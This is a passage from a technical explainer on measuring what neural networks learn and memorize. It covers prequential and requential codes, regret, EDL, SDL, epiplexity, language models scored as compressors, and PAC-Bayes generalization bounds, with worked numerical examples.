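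Forgetting is one reason. If the twenty occurrences of our exception come close together, they take 9.5 bits. If they are so far apart that the model's probability for the exception falls back to 0.1 each time, they take about 70. Networks that He and Lin trained on one kind of digit after another lost information about the earlier kinds, while those that could retrain on all the earlier images forgot almost nothing. Huang and colleagues' small language models similarly forgot rare tasks between appearances. A larger network that retains such items can have a shorter prequential code because it has stored more exceptions.

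Training again on old examples changes the code length only by changing the predictions of new ones. Bornschein and colleagues use replay streams to train on the data many times, but the code includes only the loss on each example's first appearance. Finzi and colleagues observe that this loss behaves like a test loss, because the network hasn't yet trained on the example. Suppose two networks are trained identically until the last new label has been encoded, and one then trains for another hundred passes until it reproduces every wrong label. Their prequential codes have the same length, although one network has stored far more exceptions. Estimating how much information the final weights hold requires comparing the total code length with the final model's loss, and splitting the total this way raises its own problems.

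### The four test cases in a prequential code

A random wrong label to which the learner gives a probability of 0.01 takes 6.64 bits, whether or not the learner then stores it. Storing the label saves no bits later if the photograph never appears again, and it may lengthen the code for the labels of similar photographs. If the data contain 20 copies of the photograph with the same wrong label, storing the label after the first copy shortens the code, as it did in a two-part code.

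The phone number on the lost-dog notice takes about 23 bits to encode when it appears. In a two-part code, moving the number into the model also took some extra bits to specify whose number it was. A prequential code doesn't need those extra bits, because the receiver's copy of the learner has already processed the same notice. Storing the number therefore leaves the total code length unchanged, provided that it doesn't disturb other predictions.

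The first "went" takes ten bits, as it did under the "-ed" rule alone. Storing the word then saves nearly all of those bits at each later use. In a two-part code, the 25-bit entry for the word had to be used three times before it saved more bits than it took.

The learner has to encode "criteria" before it can tell whether the word belongs to a group. In the earlier example, an irregular plural took 30 bits without the "-on" to "-a" rule and 10 with it. A learner that finds the rule after two examples uses 30 bits for "criteria", 30 for "phenomena" and 10 for "automata". The total is 70 bits, which happens to match the two-part code. A learner that finds the rule after "criteria" alone needs only 50 bits, and one that never finds it needs 90.

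A prequential code thus gives the learner a reason to store single examples that a two-part code for the same data may not give. In Feldman's example, a group seen once reappeared too rarely for an entry in the hypothesis to save as many bits as it took to describe. In a prequential code, storing the example is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the harm to other predictions.

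## Measuring the model's share of a training run's code

Every bit of a prequential message encodes a label, so its length doesn't show how many bits ended up in the weights. Suppose one learner receives the results of 1,000 coin tosses and always gives both outcomes equal probability. Its code takes 1,000 bits, and it has learned nothing. Another learner receives a million labels that follow an exact rule. Its code also takes about 1,000 bits, but nearly all of them went into learning the rule, because it needs almost none once its predictions are good.

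Researchers find the model's share by taking the total code length of the training run and subtracting the bits still needed to encode the data after training. They disagree about which loss to use to measure those remaining bits, and the choice determines whether memorized exceptions count toward the model's share.

### Three losses to subtract

The prequential code length of a training run is the area under a loss curve. The curve plots the loss on each training example just before the learner trains on it, with examples in the order the learner first meets them. A horizontal line at some reference loss splits this area. The part below the line counts as data, and the part between the line and the curve counts as learning.

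Prequential regret puts the line at the final model's average loss on the training data:

*R* = *L*_preq − Σ −log₂ *p*(*y_i* | *x_i*, θ\*),

where θ\* stands for the final weights. Excess description length (EDL) uses the final model's average loss on new data from the same source:

EDL = *L*_preq − *n* · *L*_test(θ\*).

Surplus description length (SDL) uses the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve as its baseline. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) defined it for an endless stream of examples in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Because the lowest achievable loss is usually unknown, they also let the user choose a loss that is good enough and count only the area under the loss curve that lies above it.

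"Evaluating Representations by the Complexity of Learning Low-Loss Predictors" proposes surplus description length (SDL), a measure meant not to depend on where the data happens to stop. In one of the paper's examples, the label records whether a hidden selection of the input's digits contains an odd number of ones. One learner sees the digits, and another sees only an unreliable copy of the label. If there are 100 digits, the first learner guesses for roughly 100 examples, at about one bit each, and then works out the selection exactly. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the second learner needs 0.469 bits for every label. The second learner therefore has the shorter prequential code after 100 labels (about 47 bits, compared with 100) but the longer one after 1,000 (about 469 bits, compared with 100). Measured against perfect prediction, the SDL is about 100 bits for the first learner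 and infinite for the second, because the second learner's code keeps growing with every label.

The three reference losses can give very different results for the same training run. Suppose a careless worker has reversed 10% of 10,000 yes-or-no labels, so no predictor can average less than 0.469 bits per label on new labels. A network averages 0.52 bits per label on its first pass. After many more passes, it has memorized nearly all of the worker's errors.

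| Measure | Loss subtracted per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential code | none | 5,200 |
| Regret | 0.02 (final model, training labels) | 5,000 |
| SDL, up to this point | 0.469 (best achievable) | 510 |
| EDL | 0.50 (final model, new labels) | 200 |

The regret is large because the final model reproduces errors that no rule could have predicted. SDL doesn't depend on the final model, so it would be 510 bits even if training had stopped after the first pass. EDL is lower than SDL because the final model predicts new labels slightly worse than the best rule does.

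From the definitions, regret and EDL differ by exactly *n* times the generalization gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss:

*R*/*n* = (*L*_test − *L*_train) + EDL/*n*.

In the example, 0.50 = 0.48 + 0.02.

### Random labels

Regret and EDL differ most clearly on random labels, which contain nothing to learn. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 coin-toss labels and gives each one a probability of 1/2 when it first appears. The prequential code takes 1,000 bits. The network then memorizes the labels in later passes, so its training loss falls almost to zero and the regret is about 1,000 bits. If it still gives new labels a probability of 1/2, its test loss is one bit per label and the EDL is zero.

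A network that has memorized its training labels may also be overconfident on new cases. If it gives one of the two labels a probability of 0.9 but is right only half the time, encoding new labels takes an average of 1.74 bits each. The EDL is then 1,000 − 1,737, or −737 bits. A network retrained to memorize the earlier labels before each new one arrives may be just as overconfident throughout the first pass.

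| Network trained on 1,000 random labels | Prequential code | Regret | SDL | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes late, unsure on new cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorizes late, overconfident on new cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −737 |
| Memorizes throughout, always overconfident | 1,737 | 1,737 | 737 | 0 |

All three networks store the same 1,000 bits of labels. Only regret reflects this storage, and in the last row it exceeds 1,000 bits.

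In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. On average, the loss on an example when it first appears equals the test loss at that point. To get the expected EDL, subtract the final test loss from each of these test losses and add up the differences. If training never raises the test loss, none of the differences is negative.

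That condition excludes the network in the second row, which became worse on new cases while it memorized. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL can be negative for such networks. They also state that the expected EDL is zero for random labels, but their proof assumes a well-behaved learner that starts with roughly equal probabilities. A network that starts overconfident and learns to be unsure would have a positive EDL on random labels. In their experiments on fine-tuned language models, the EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels.

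### Rare rules and recurring facts

EDL gives little weight to a rule that rarely applies. Donoway and colleagues consider data from several separate groups, each with its own rule. If a group makes up a fraction π of the data and its rule saves Δ bits on each member, learning the rule lowers the average test loss by πΔ. For example, learning a rule that saves one bit on 1% of cases lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits.

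However, rarity doesn't necessarily reduce the number of bits that the rule contributes to EDL. Suppose a learner needs 20 examples from a group to find the rule, and each takes one more bit to encode than it would if the learner already knew the rule. The total is 20 bits whether the group makes up 1% of the data or 10%. The learner needs about 2,000 training examples to find the rule in the first case and about 200 in the second.

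Donoway and colleagues treat arbitrary recurring facts in a similar way, with a model based on the problem of collecting a full set of coupons. Suppose there are *K* equally common facts. The learner knows each one perfectly after seeing it once, and an unknown fact takes Δ bits. After *n* examples, the expected EDL is about

*K*Δ[1 − (1 + *u*)e^(−*u*)], where *u* = *n*/*K*.

With 1,000 facts of 10 bits each, this gives the following results. The regret is simply ten bits for every fact stored.

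| Examples seen | Facts stored | Regret (bits) | EDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 952 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 6,321 | 2,642 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 9,933 | 9,596 |

After 100 examples, the learner has stored 952 bits of true information that will be useful later. But it has yet to store about 90% of the facts that new data will contain, so its test loss has fallen only from 10 bits to about 9. EDL subtracts that loss for each of the 100 examples, which leaves very little. Once the learner has seen nearly all the facts, EDL counts nearly all the stored bits, although no general rule connects the facts. A low EDL can therefore mean that the stored items are useless or that the learner has seen too few of the facts.

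### What regret says about the weights

Blier and Ollivier argued informally that a prequential code contains a description of the trained network. Yang and colleagues make this precise for regret. They prove that, under a condition on the final network,

E[*R*] ≥ *H*(θ | *X*) − *H*(θ | *X*, *Y*) + E[KL(*P* ‖ *Q*_preq)].

Here *H* is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something under the best code for its source. If we kept the training inputs *X* fixed, drew new labels *Y* from the source many times, and trained a network on each set, *H*(θ | *X*) would be the number of bits needed to specify one of the resulting networks. *H*(θ | *X*, *Y*) is the part of this that comes from random choices during training, and it is zero if the random seed is fixed. The last term is how many more bits the prequential code uses than a code based on the true label probabilities.

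Yang and colleagues call the difference between the two entropies the expected description length of the weights. It is unusual in covering only the unpredictable part of the labels that the weights have stored. If the inputs determine the labels exactly, drawing the labels again never changes them, so training with a fixed seed always gives the same network. The description length is then zero, however complicated the rule the network has learned, and all the bits used to learn the rule are in the last term. If the labels are 1,000 coin tosses and the network memorizes them, the description length is 1,000 bits and the last term is zero, provided that the network initially gave each label a probability of 1/2. Regret is a bound on the sum of the description length and the last term, so a large regret may come from learning a rule, memorizing exceptions, or both.

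The condition is that the final network must give the training labels at least as much probability as would someone who inferred them from the inputs and the final weights. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits nearly all the labels and many different sets of labels would lead to the same weights, but they couldn't check it directly. It fails if the network underfits, and it can fail if the network memorizes so strongly that its weights identify the labels almost uniquely. With a fixed seed and weights stored to many digits, changing a single label would usually change the weights at least slightly, so the condition may often fail.

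The failure matters little when the network fits its labels well. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the regret can fall short of the bound by at most the final model's total loss on the training labels. For 1,000 random labels, each memorized with 99.9% confidence, that loss is 1.4 bits.

Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee about the number of errors on a fixed test set, but it is too weak to be useful. With *m* training examples and *n* test examples, it rules out only outcomes with a probability below 1/C(*m* + *n*, *m*). If a predictor makes exactly *n* errors across all *m* + *n* examples, a random split has exactly this probability of putting them all in the test set. Even with zero regret, the guarantee therefore does not rule out the network being wrong on every test example.

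The evidence that regret is related to generalization is experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 images from CIFAR-10. The networks had 56, 83 or 110 layers and differed in batch size, random seed, sample, and strength of weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The researchers encoded each sample in up to 40 blocks of increasing size. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between regret and the generalization gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An estimate of the information that the weights held about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with these two measures of the gap.

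They also trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, varying the depth, the weight decay, and the share of units switched off at random during training. The correlations were again above 0.9. Three small networks with heavy weight decay had negative regret, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because they had learned too little, with training accuracy below 25%.

These correlations are not very surprising, because regret per example equals the generalization gap in loss plus EDL per example. Regret and the gap will therefore be strongly correlated unless EDL varies a great deal between networks. The experiments show that regret can indicate the size of the gap without a test set, since the learner's loss on each new block serves as a test loss. But they don't establish that a short description of the weights is the reason networks with low regret generalize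 well.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

The area above the final loss also gives a quick estimate of epiplexity, the length of the program in the shortest expected two-part code within a limit on computing time. Finzi and colleagues estimate the length of a trained network as

Σ [log₂ 1/*P_i(Z_i)* − log₂ 1/*P_M(Z_i)*],

where *Z_i* is a training example, *P_i* is the model just before it trains on that example, and *P_M* is the final model. Training a network of *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and using it to encode a data set of *D′* tokens takes about 2*ND′*. For each limit on computing time, they look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total. The area for that network is the estimated epiplexity, and its loss on held-out data gives the estimate of the random part.

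The formula relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Apart from small terms, the length of the shortest program for the model equals the length of the shortest program for the model and data together, minus that of the shortest program for the data once the model is known. Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why their use of the theorem isn't rigorous. The first is that the code lengths they measure are only upper limits on the lengths of the shortest programs, and the difference between two upper limits can be too low or too high. Suppose the shortest program takes 1,000 bits for the model and data together and 900 bits for the data once the model is known, so the model accounts for 100. If the measured codes take 1,050 and 1,000 bits, the estimate is only 50.

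The second reason is that the theorem guarantees a short program for the model exists, but not that the program finishes within the time limit.

Overfitting also makes the model's share harder to measure. If the network trains on each example only once, its loss on the training data stays close to its loss on new data. After repeated passes the two can differ widely, and an estimate that subtracts the training loss will count memorized examples as structure. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) subtracts the final training loss after several passes. To limit the effect, it chooses the pass with the lowest sum of this estimate, suitably scaled, and the loss on held-out data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) subtracts the current training loss instead of the final one because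 it selects data during training. These variants all estimate "epiplexity" but measure different things.

### Requential coding

Subtracting a loss gives a number, but not a message from which a receiver could rebuild just the model. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) construct such a message. They train a "student" network on samples it generates itself. A "teacher" network, which trains on real data, selects the samples, and the code records only these selections.

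The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the student and the same random seed, but only the sender has the teacher. Each training step then works as follows.

1. Both copies of the student can generate the same numbered list of candidate samples, because they use the same seed. A sample is usually a whole batch of text or images.
2. The sender compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the candidates. The sender picks one by a rule that makes the chosen sample follow the teacher's distribution.
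3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate.
4. The receiver regenerates the candidate, and both parties train their copies of the student on it.

For a simple case, suppose a sample is a single letter. The student gives A and B a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives A 90% and B 10%. The sender could go through the student's list, accepting every A and one in nine of the B's. The accepted letters would then be A 90% of the time, as the teacher's distribution requires. Qiu and colleagues use this method to explain the idea, but more efficient ones need only about

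KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q(x)* log₂ [*Q(x)*/*P(x)*]

bits per message, where *Q* is the teacher's distribution and *P* the student's. In the example this is 0.53 bits. If the student also gave A a probability of 90%, it would be zero, because any sample from the student would do. A prequential code would still need 0.47 bits on average to transmit a particular letter from that distribution. Requential coding avoids this cost because the receiver needs only some typical sample, not the one that occurred in the real data.

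Each message has an expected length of at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits. With large batches, the overhead beyond KL hardly matters, so the length of the whole code is roughly the sum of the KL terms. On a graph of loss on real data, this sum is approximately the area between the student's curve and the teacher's.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on networks with about 100 million parameters, trained on two text datasets and one image dataset. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. In another experiment, they trained networks on several kinds of data, using 5 billion tokens of each. The requential codes were short for random strings and simple repeating strings, longer for images, and longest for text. The prequential codes for random strings, images and text were similar in length because they included the randomness in the data.

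Finzi and colleagues compared requential estimates of epiplexity with estimates from the loss curve. The loss-curve estimates were usually several times larger, but the two correlated well, especially among similar data sets. Requential estimates took 2 to 10 times as long to compute. Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend the loss curve for rough rankings and requential coding for accurate figures.

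A requential code describes the student, not the teacher or any other existing model. Compressing an existing network this way requires distillation, which means training a student to imitate it. The student is only an approximate copy. The code's length depends on the choice of teachers. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, and they expect better teachers to shorten it further.

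The code also never gets shorter as training continues. If the student learns a fact and later forgets it, the bits used to convey the fact remain in the message, so the code length is larger than the amount of information in the final weights. Qiu and colleagues consider it an open question whether a code could leave out what the student has forgotten.

Encoding a real message is extremely slow because the sender has to examine about 2^KL candidates, which is about 10³⁰ for a batch with a KL of 100 bits. Splitting the batch into ten blocks of 10 bits each would reduce the search to about 1,000 candidates per block, but it would raise the limit on the expected length from about 119 bits to about 221, because every block has its own overhead. Decoding takes little more computation than ordinary training. Researchers who only need the code length can skip the search, draw samples directly from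 the teacher and add up the KL terms, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

### Exceptions that the student never sees

Distillation may also lose many of the teacher's stored exceptions. Suppose a teacher has memorized a million phone numbers, each from a single notice, for a total of 23 million bits. If it reproduces each notice once in a billion samples on average, a student that trains on a million samples will see only about 1,000 of the numbers and can't learn the rest. The requential code would contain about 23,000 bits for phone numbers instead of 23 million.

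The omission would barely raise the student's average loss. The student would need an extra 23 bits about once in every 1,000 samples from the teacher, or 0.023 bits per sample. A student can therefore match the teacher very closely on average loss while lacking almost all of the teacher's rare facts.

One technique that Qiu and colleagues use to shorten the code could cause more exceptions to be forgotten. At intervals, they replace the teacher with a copy of the student, then train this new teacher on more real data until it matches the old teacher's loss on held-out data. The new teacher starts without any exceptions the student hasn't yet learned, and it can match the old loss without relearning those that don't help with the held-out data.

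This argument is an inference from how distillation works, not an experimental result. Qiu and colleagues measured average losses and code lengths, which can't show whether the student retained particular items. They found that the code grows when the teacher trains repeatedly on the same data, but it grows with every training step, whether or not the data repeats. A direct test would plant random strings in the teacher's training data and check how many the student can reproduce.

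If exceptions disappear in this way, a short requential code shows that some network with nearly the same average loss as the original has a short description, but the original network, with all its stored exceptions, may not have one.

### The four test cases when only the model's share counts

A random wrong label that the model assigns a probability of 0.01 takes 6.64 bits to encode when it first appears. If the final model reproduces the label, nearly all of those bits count towards regret. They don't count towards EDL, because equally unpredictable errors in new data would take just as many bits. EDL falls if memorizing the label makes other predictions worse. A requential student that generates its own pictures will probably never see the mislabeled photograph. If it proposed labels for the teacher's training photographs, it could learn the wrong label, which would take about 6.5 bits.

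The phone number on the lost-dog notice adds about 23 bits to regret if the model stores it and none if it doesn't. It adds nothing to EDL on average, since new notices will contain other numbers that the model can't predict. The requential code will probably leave this number out.

"Went" counts under every measure. The final model predicts it almost perfectly in both old and new text, so nearly all of the ten bits for its first appearance count towards regret, SDL and EDL. The teacher also uses the word often enough for the student to learn it. If the student learned it from a single sample, the requential code would need a little under ten bits for it.

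For the rare group, the result depends on what the learner has learned by the end of training. In the earlier example, a learner that found the "-on" to "-a" rule after two words used 70 bits for three plurals. With the rule, each plural takes 10 bits. If the final model has kept only the rule, regret and EDL are both 70 − 30 = 40 bits. If it has also memorized the three words, regret rises to 70 bits, while EDL stays at 40 as long as new data contain other members of the group. If the data end at "criteria" and the learner has memorized the word without finding the rule, regret is 30 bits and EDL is zero, because the next such plural would still take 30. SDL is still 20 bits in that case, because the best predictor would have used only 10.

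## Language models as compressors and the cost of their weights

A language model becomes a lossless compressor when a sender and a receiver both run it and an arithmetic coder uses its probabilities to encode text as bits, as in the "AIXI" example. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) explain in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that the message takes at most −log₂ *p(x)* + 2 bits, where *p(x)* is the model's probability for the whole text *x*. The two extra bits are added once per text, whatever its length. If a model's average loss is 3 bits per token, a text of 1,000 tokens takes at most 3,002 bits. At four bytes per token, the original text takes 32,000 bits, so the message is about 9.4% of its size.

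Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder. Gzip, a standard file compression program, can be used as a predictor by giving each possible next byte a probability of 2^(−*k*), where *k* is the number of bits the byte would add to the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to fill in the right half of a photograph, and the result was much noisier than that of Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Mazor and colleagues prove that an efficient compressor always yields an equally good predictor if, like arithmetic coding, it preserves alphabetical order, giving earlier codewords to earlier texts. Without that condition, and if one-way functions exist, some sources have a fast, optimal compressor but no fast predictor that comes close to it.

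*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) points out that a good average compression rate can hide poor predictions in particular contexts. A model can therefore compress well overall while lacking many rare facts.

### Three scores for the same model

Researchers score language models as compressors in three ways. The raw score on new text is the length of the arithmetic coder's message divided by the original size of the text. The adjusted score adds the size of the model to the length of the message, which gives the length of a two-part code, and then divides by the original size. The third score applies the raw formula to text from the model's training data.

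The receiver can't decode the message without the model, so the sender must transmit either the weights or a training recipe that produces the same network, as in a prequential code (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss et al., *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, 2024).

If the weights aren't counted, a model can score almost perfectly on text it has already seen without compressing anything. For example, no code chosen in advance can be expected to shorten a gigabyte of random bytes. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models trained at 16 bits per parameter can memorize about 3.64 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 2.2 billion parameters could memorize the whole gigabyte. Its raw score would be close to 0%, but its weights would take up 4.4 GB, so its adjusted score would be about 440%. Even a perfect code for the weights would only lower this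 to 100%, because the weights would still have to store the random bytes.

On ordinary text, the third score reflects both memorization and general skill. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) compares a passage's code length under one model with its code length under a reference model. If the passage takes 500 bits under the first model and 800 under the reference, the 300 bits saved may come from better prediction of English in general, from training on that passage, or from both.

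### A gigabyte of Wikipedia

Delétang and colleagues reported both raw and adjusted scores in the 2023 study that made this way of testing language models well known. They compressed one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grayscale image patches, recorded speech and random bytes. They used Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 2 and some small networks they had trained on the first 100 megabytes of the Wikipedia file. For the adjusted score, they added 2 bytes per parameter to the compressed size. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size.

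| Compressor | Wikipedia, raw | Wikipedia, adjusted | Images, raw | Speech, raw | Random bytes, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3 | 211.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| Chinchilla 7B | 10.2 | 1,410.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 101.6 |
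| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 1,408.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

Llama 2 7B compresses the Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, far better than the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2. But its 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB, which is 14 times the size of the text, so the adjusted score is 1,408.9%. The gzip and LZMA2 programs take up a few kilobytes at most. Compressing the weights hardly helps. When Delétang and colleagues tried it on a network with 38 million parameters, gzip reduced the weights to 92.2% of their size and LZMA2 to 89.1%.

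The language models were also at a disadvantage because they processed the data in separate 2,048-byte pieces, while gzip and LZMA2 could use the whole file. On the same pieces of Wikipedia, gzip compressed the text only to 48.1% of its original size and LZMA2 to 50.0%.

The results for images and speech are good evidence that low raw scores don't come only from stored text. Chinchilla trained mainly on text, yet its largest version compressed the images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning. The small network couldn't learn in context. It used about 18 bits for each 8-bit random byte because, like the networks that had memorized random labels, it made confident predictions that were usually wrong.

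Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage in the Wikipedia column may come from passages it had memorized. We can't tell how much from the raw score.

### How much data pays for the weights

The adjusted score is the raw score plus the ratio of the size of the weights to the size of the data. On 1 TB of text, the 14 GB of weights in Llama 2 7B add 1.4 percentage points, for a total of 10.3%. The weights of a model ten times larger would add 14 points. The table compares two sizes of Chinchilla, assuming that the raw scores measured on one gigabyte hold for any amount of text.

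| Amount of text | Chinchilla 7B, adjusted | Chinchilla 70B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 1,410.2% | 14,008.3% |
| 1 TB | 11.6% | 22.3% |
| 10 TB | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| 100 TB | 10.2% | 8.4% |

The larger model has 126 GB of extra weights and saves 1.9 bytes for every 100 bytes of text, so its total description length, weights included, is shorter once the text exceeds about 6.6 TB. This is the break-even condition from the two-part code, applied to a whole model instead of a single exception. By the same calculation, Llama 2 7B gives a shorter total than LZMA2 beyond about 100 GB.

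The assumption about raw scores is strong, because several terabytes of text would include languages, subjects and formats that are rare in English Wikipedia. The models might predict this material less well, and the larger model's advantage might grow or shrink, which would move the break-even point.

Delétang and colleagues tested the effect of data size directly with small networks and Wikipedia files of different lengths. For each file, the adjusted score improved as the networks grew, then got worse. The best network size was larger for longer files. They conclude that the size of the data set limits how large a model can usefully be for compression.

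The same limit applies to the exceptions a model stores. At 3.64 bits per parameter, a 25-bit fact uses the capacity of about seven parameters, which take up 110 bits at 2 bytes each. If storing the fact saves 20 bits per use, the savings exceed those 110 bits at the sixth use. Storing a fact that occurs once in every 100 GB of text therefore shortens the total description of a 1 TB message, but not of a 100 GB one.

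Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues looked for networks small enough to compete with ordinary compressors on 1 GB of data when the weights count toward the compressed size. They trained networks of 0.8 to 40.3 MB on 165 GB of text, images, audio or a mixture, then compressed data from other sources. Their best network compressed audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC, a format designed for audio. A network that trained on the audio while compressing it, so that its weights didn't need to be transmitted, reached 51%. The small networks did poorly on any kind of data missing from their training.

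A 40.3 MB network can hold at most about 0.02% as much information as 165 GB of files, so it has little room for rare exceptions. Its success must depend mostly on patterns that recur throughout the data.

### Codes that depend on what the weights contain

The adjusted score counts a fixed 2 bytes per parameter, so it penalizes a model for its size regardless of what the model has stored. Qiu and colleagues measure the stored content with requential coding, which records only which of a student network's own samples a teacher network selected to train the student.

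They first trained networks with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, using web text split into characters and small images. On a second collection of web text, they used 20 billion tokens and networks with up to a billion parameters. To compare the networks at equal loss, they measured how many bits of code each one needed to reach the final loss of the smallest. The larger networks needed fewer bits, despite having up to two orders of magnitude more parameters, and the largest needed far less than one bit per parameter. Groups of two, four or eight networks with averaged predictions also had a shorter code than a single network at the same loss.

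A large network reaches a small network's final loss early in its own training, when it has seen less data. This result therefore compares a partly trained large network with a fully trained small one. It doesn't show that the large network still has the shorter code after it has finished training and stored more exceptions.

The larger networks' short codes also take more computation to decode, because the receiver has to retrain the student. Each token takes roughly 145 times as many operations with 247 million parameters as with 1.7 million. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger networks' advantage comes partly from this extra computation. They think smaller networks would plausibly compress further if a larger model helped encode their training data.

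In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained each network on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. The code took about one bit per parameter. When they left out the smallest networks, this number fell as a power law with network size. The total number of bits still rose, but more slowly than the number of parameters.

Total bits can rise while bits per parameter fall. If the total is *L* = *aN*^*b* for *N* parameters, with *b* between 0 and 1, then *L* rises with *N* while *L*/*N* = *aN*^(*b*−1) falls. The example below uses *b* = 0.8, chosen only for illustration.

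| Parameters | Training tokens | Total code (bits) | Bits per parameter | Bits per training token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 100 million | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 631 million | 0.63 | 0.032 |

The larger network is a much longer hypothesis in total, but it takes fewer bits per parameter and fewer bits relative to the amount of text it learned from. Using fewer bits per parameter therefore doesn't mean that larger networks store less in total.

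### From code length to a guarantee

A short code for a model can guarantee that it will do nearly as well on new data as on its training data. Qiu and colleagues use a guarantee of this kind known as a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In its simplest form, a learner receives *n* independent examples and returns a model *h* whose loss on any example is between 0 and Δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

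*R(h)* ≤ *R̂(h)* + Δ √[(*L(h)* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)].

Here *R̂(h)* is the average loss on the training examples, *R(h)* is the expected loss on new ones, and *L(h)* is the length of *h* in a prefix code fixed before the data arrive.

For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that the training loss is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²/Δ²). But the learner chooses its model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every possible model. The proof gives each model a share δ·2^(−*L(h)*) of the chance of failure, and by Kraft's inequality these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2*n*ε²/Δ²) equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula. A model with a longer code gets a smaller share, so its margin ε is wider.

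In the earlier example, a 100-bit rule is wrong on ten of 1,000 items. If the items are independent samples and δ is 1%, the formula guarantees an error rate of at most 20.2% on new items. Storing the ten exceptions as strings of 40 digits adds about 378 bits. The entries can't refer to positions in the training list, because the code has to be fixed before the list exists. With the exceptions stored, the training error falls to zero, but the guaranteed maximum rises to 41.0%, even though the true error rate barely changes. The entries affect only ten of about a trillion possible inputs.

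The simple formula doesn't apply token by token to text, because tokens depend on the ones before them. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved a version that does. It depends on the complexity *C*, which is approximately *L(h)* ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. The guaranteed gap between training loss and expected loss is roughly

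*C* ln *V* + (Σ + √2) √*C*,

where *V* is the number of different tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. This formula measures loss with natural logarithms, so one divides by ln 2 to get bits. The guarantee covers only other tokens that could have followed the same training contexts, so it says little about entirely new documents.

Finzi and colleagues encoded the weights by quantization, rounding each one to a few bits. Their typical case has 3 bits per weight, 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and the guaranteed limit on the gap above it is about 2.6 bits, including the error from rounding. Random guessing would take 15.6 bits per token, so the guarantee is meaningful but loose.

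They then evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each weight rounded to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because the rounding failed. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the weights take 0.2 bits per token at every model size, so *C* can't fall as models grow. The guarantee still improved for larger models, which had a lower training loss, less variation in the loss and less damage from rounding.

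Finzi and colleagues also estimated the information in the weights by prequential regret. The estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters held about 3.2 times as many bits. It exceeded 4 bits per parameter for every model they tested, and they expect it to drop below that only at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues used the requential code length in the same bound. With 20 tokens per parameter, their guarantee was tighter than one based on a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that did no damage. It also improved with scale because *C* fell. On text split into characters, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.38 bits per character at 247 million parameters. When every network trained on the same 2 billion characters, the guaranteed loss fell from 2.18 bits per character for the smallest network to 1.99 for the largest. These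 guarantees apply to the student, which may lack many exceptions that a normally trained network of the same size would store.

Over several passes through the same 100 million tokens, the guarantee was best after about one pass and then got worse, because the penalty for complexity rose faster than the training loss fell. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as gradual memorization. That is plausible, but some of the rise would happen without memorization, because every training step adds bits to a requential code and repeated passes supply no new tokens to spread them over. The experiment doesn't show how many of the added bits describe individual examples.

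### Tests that leave the weights out

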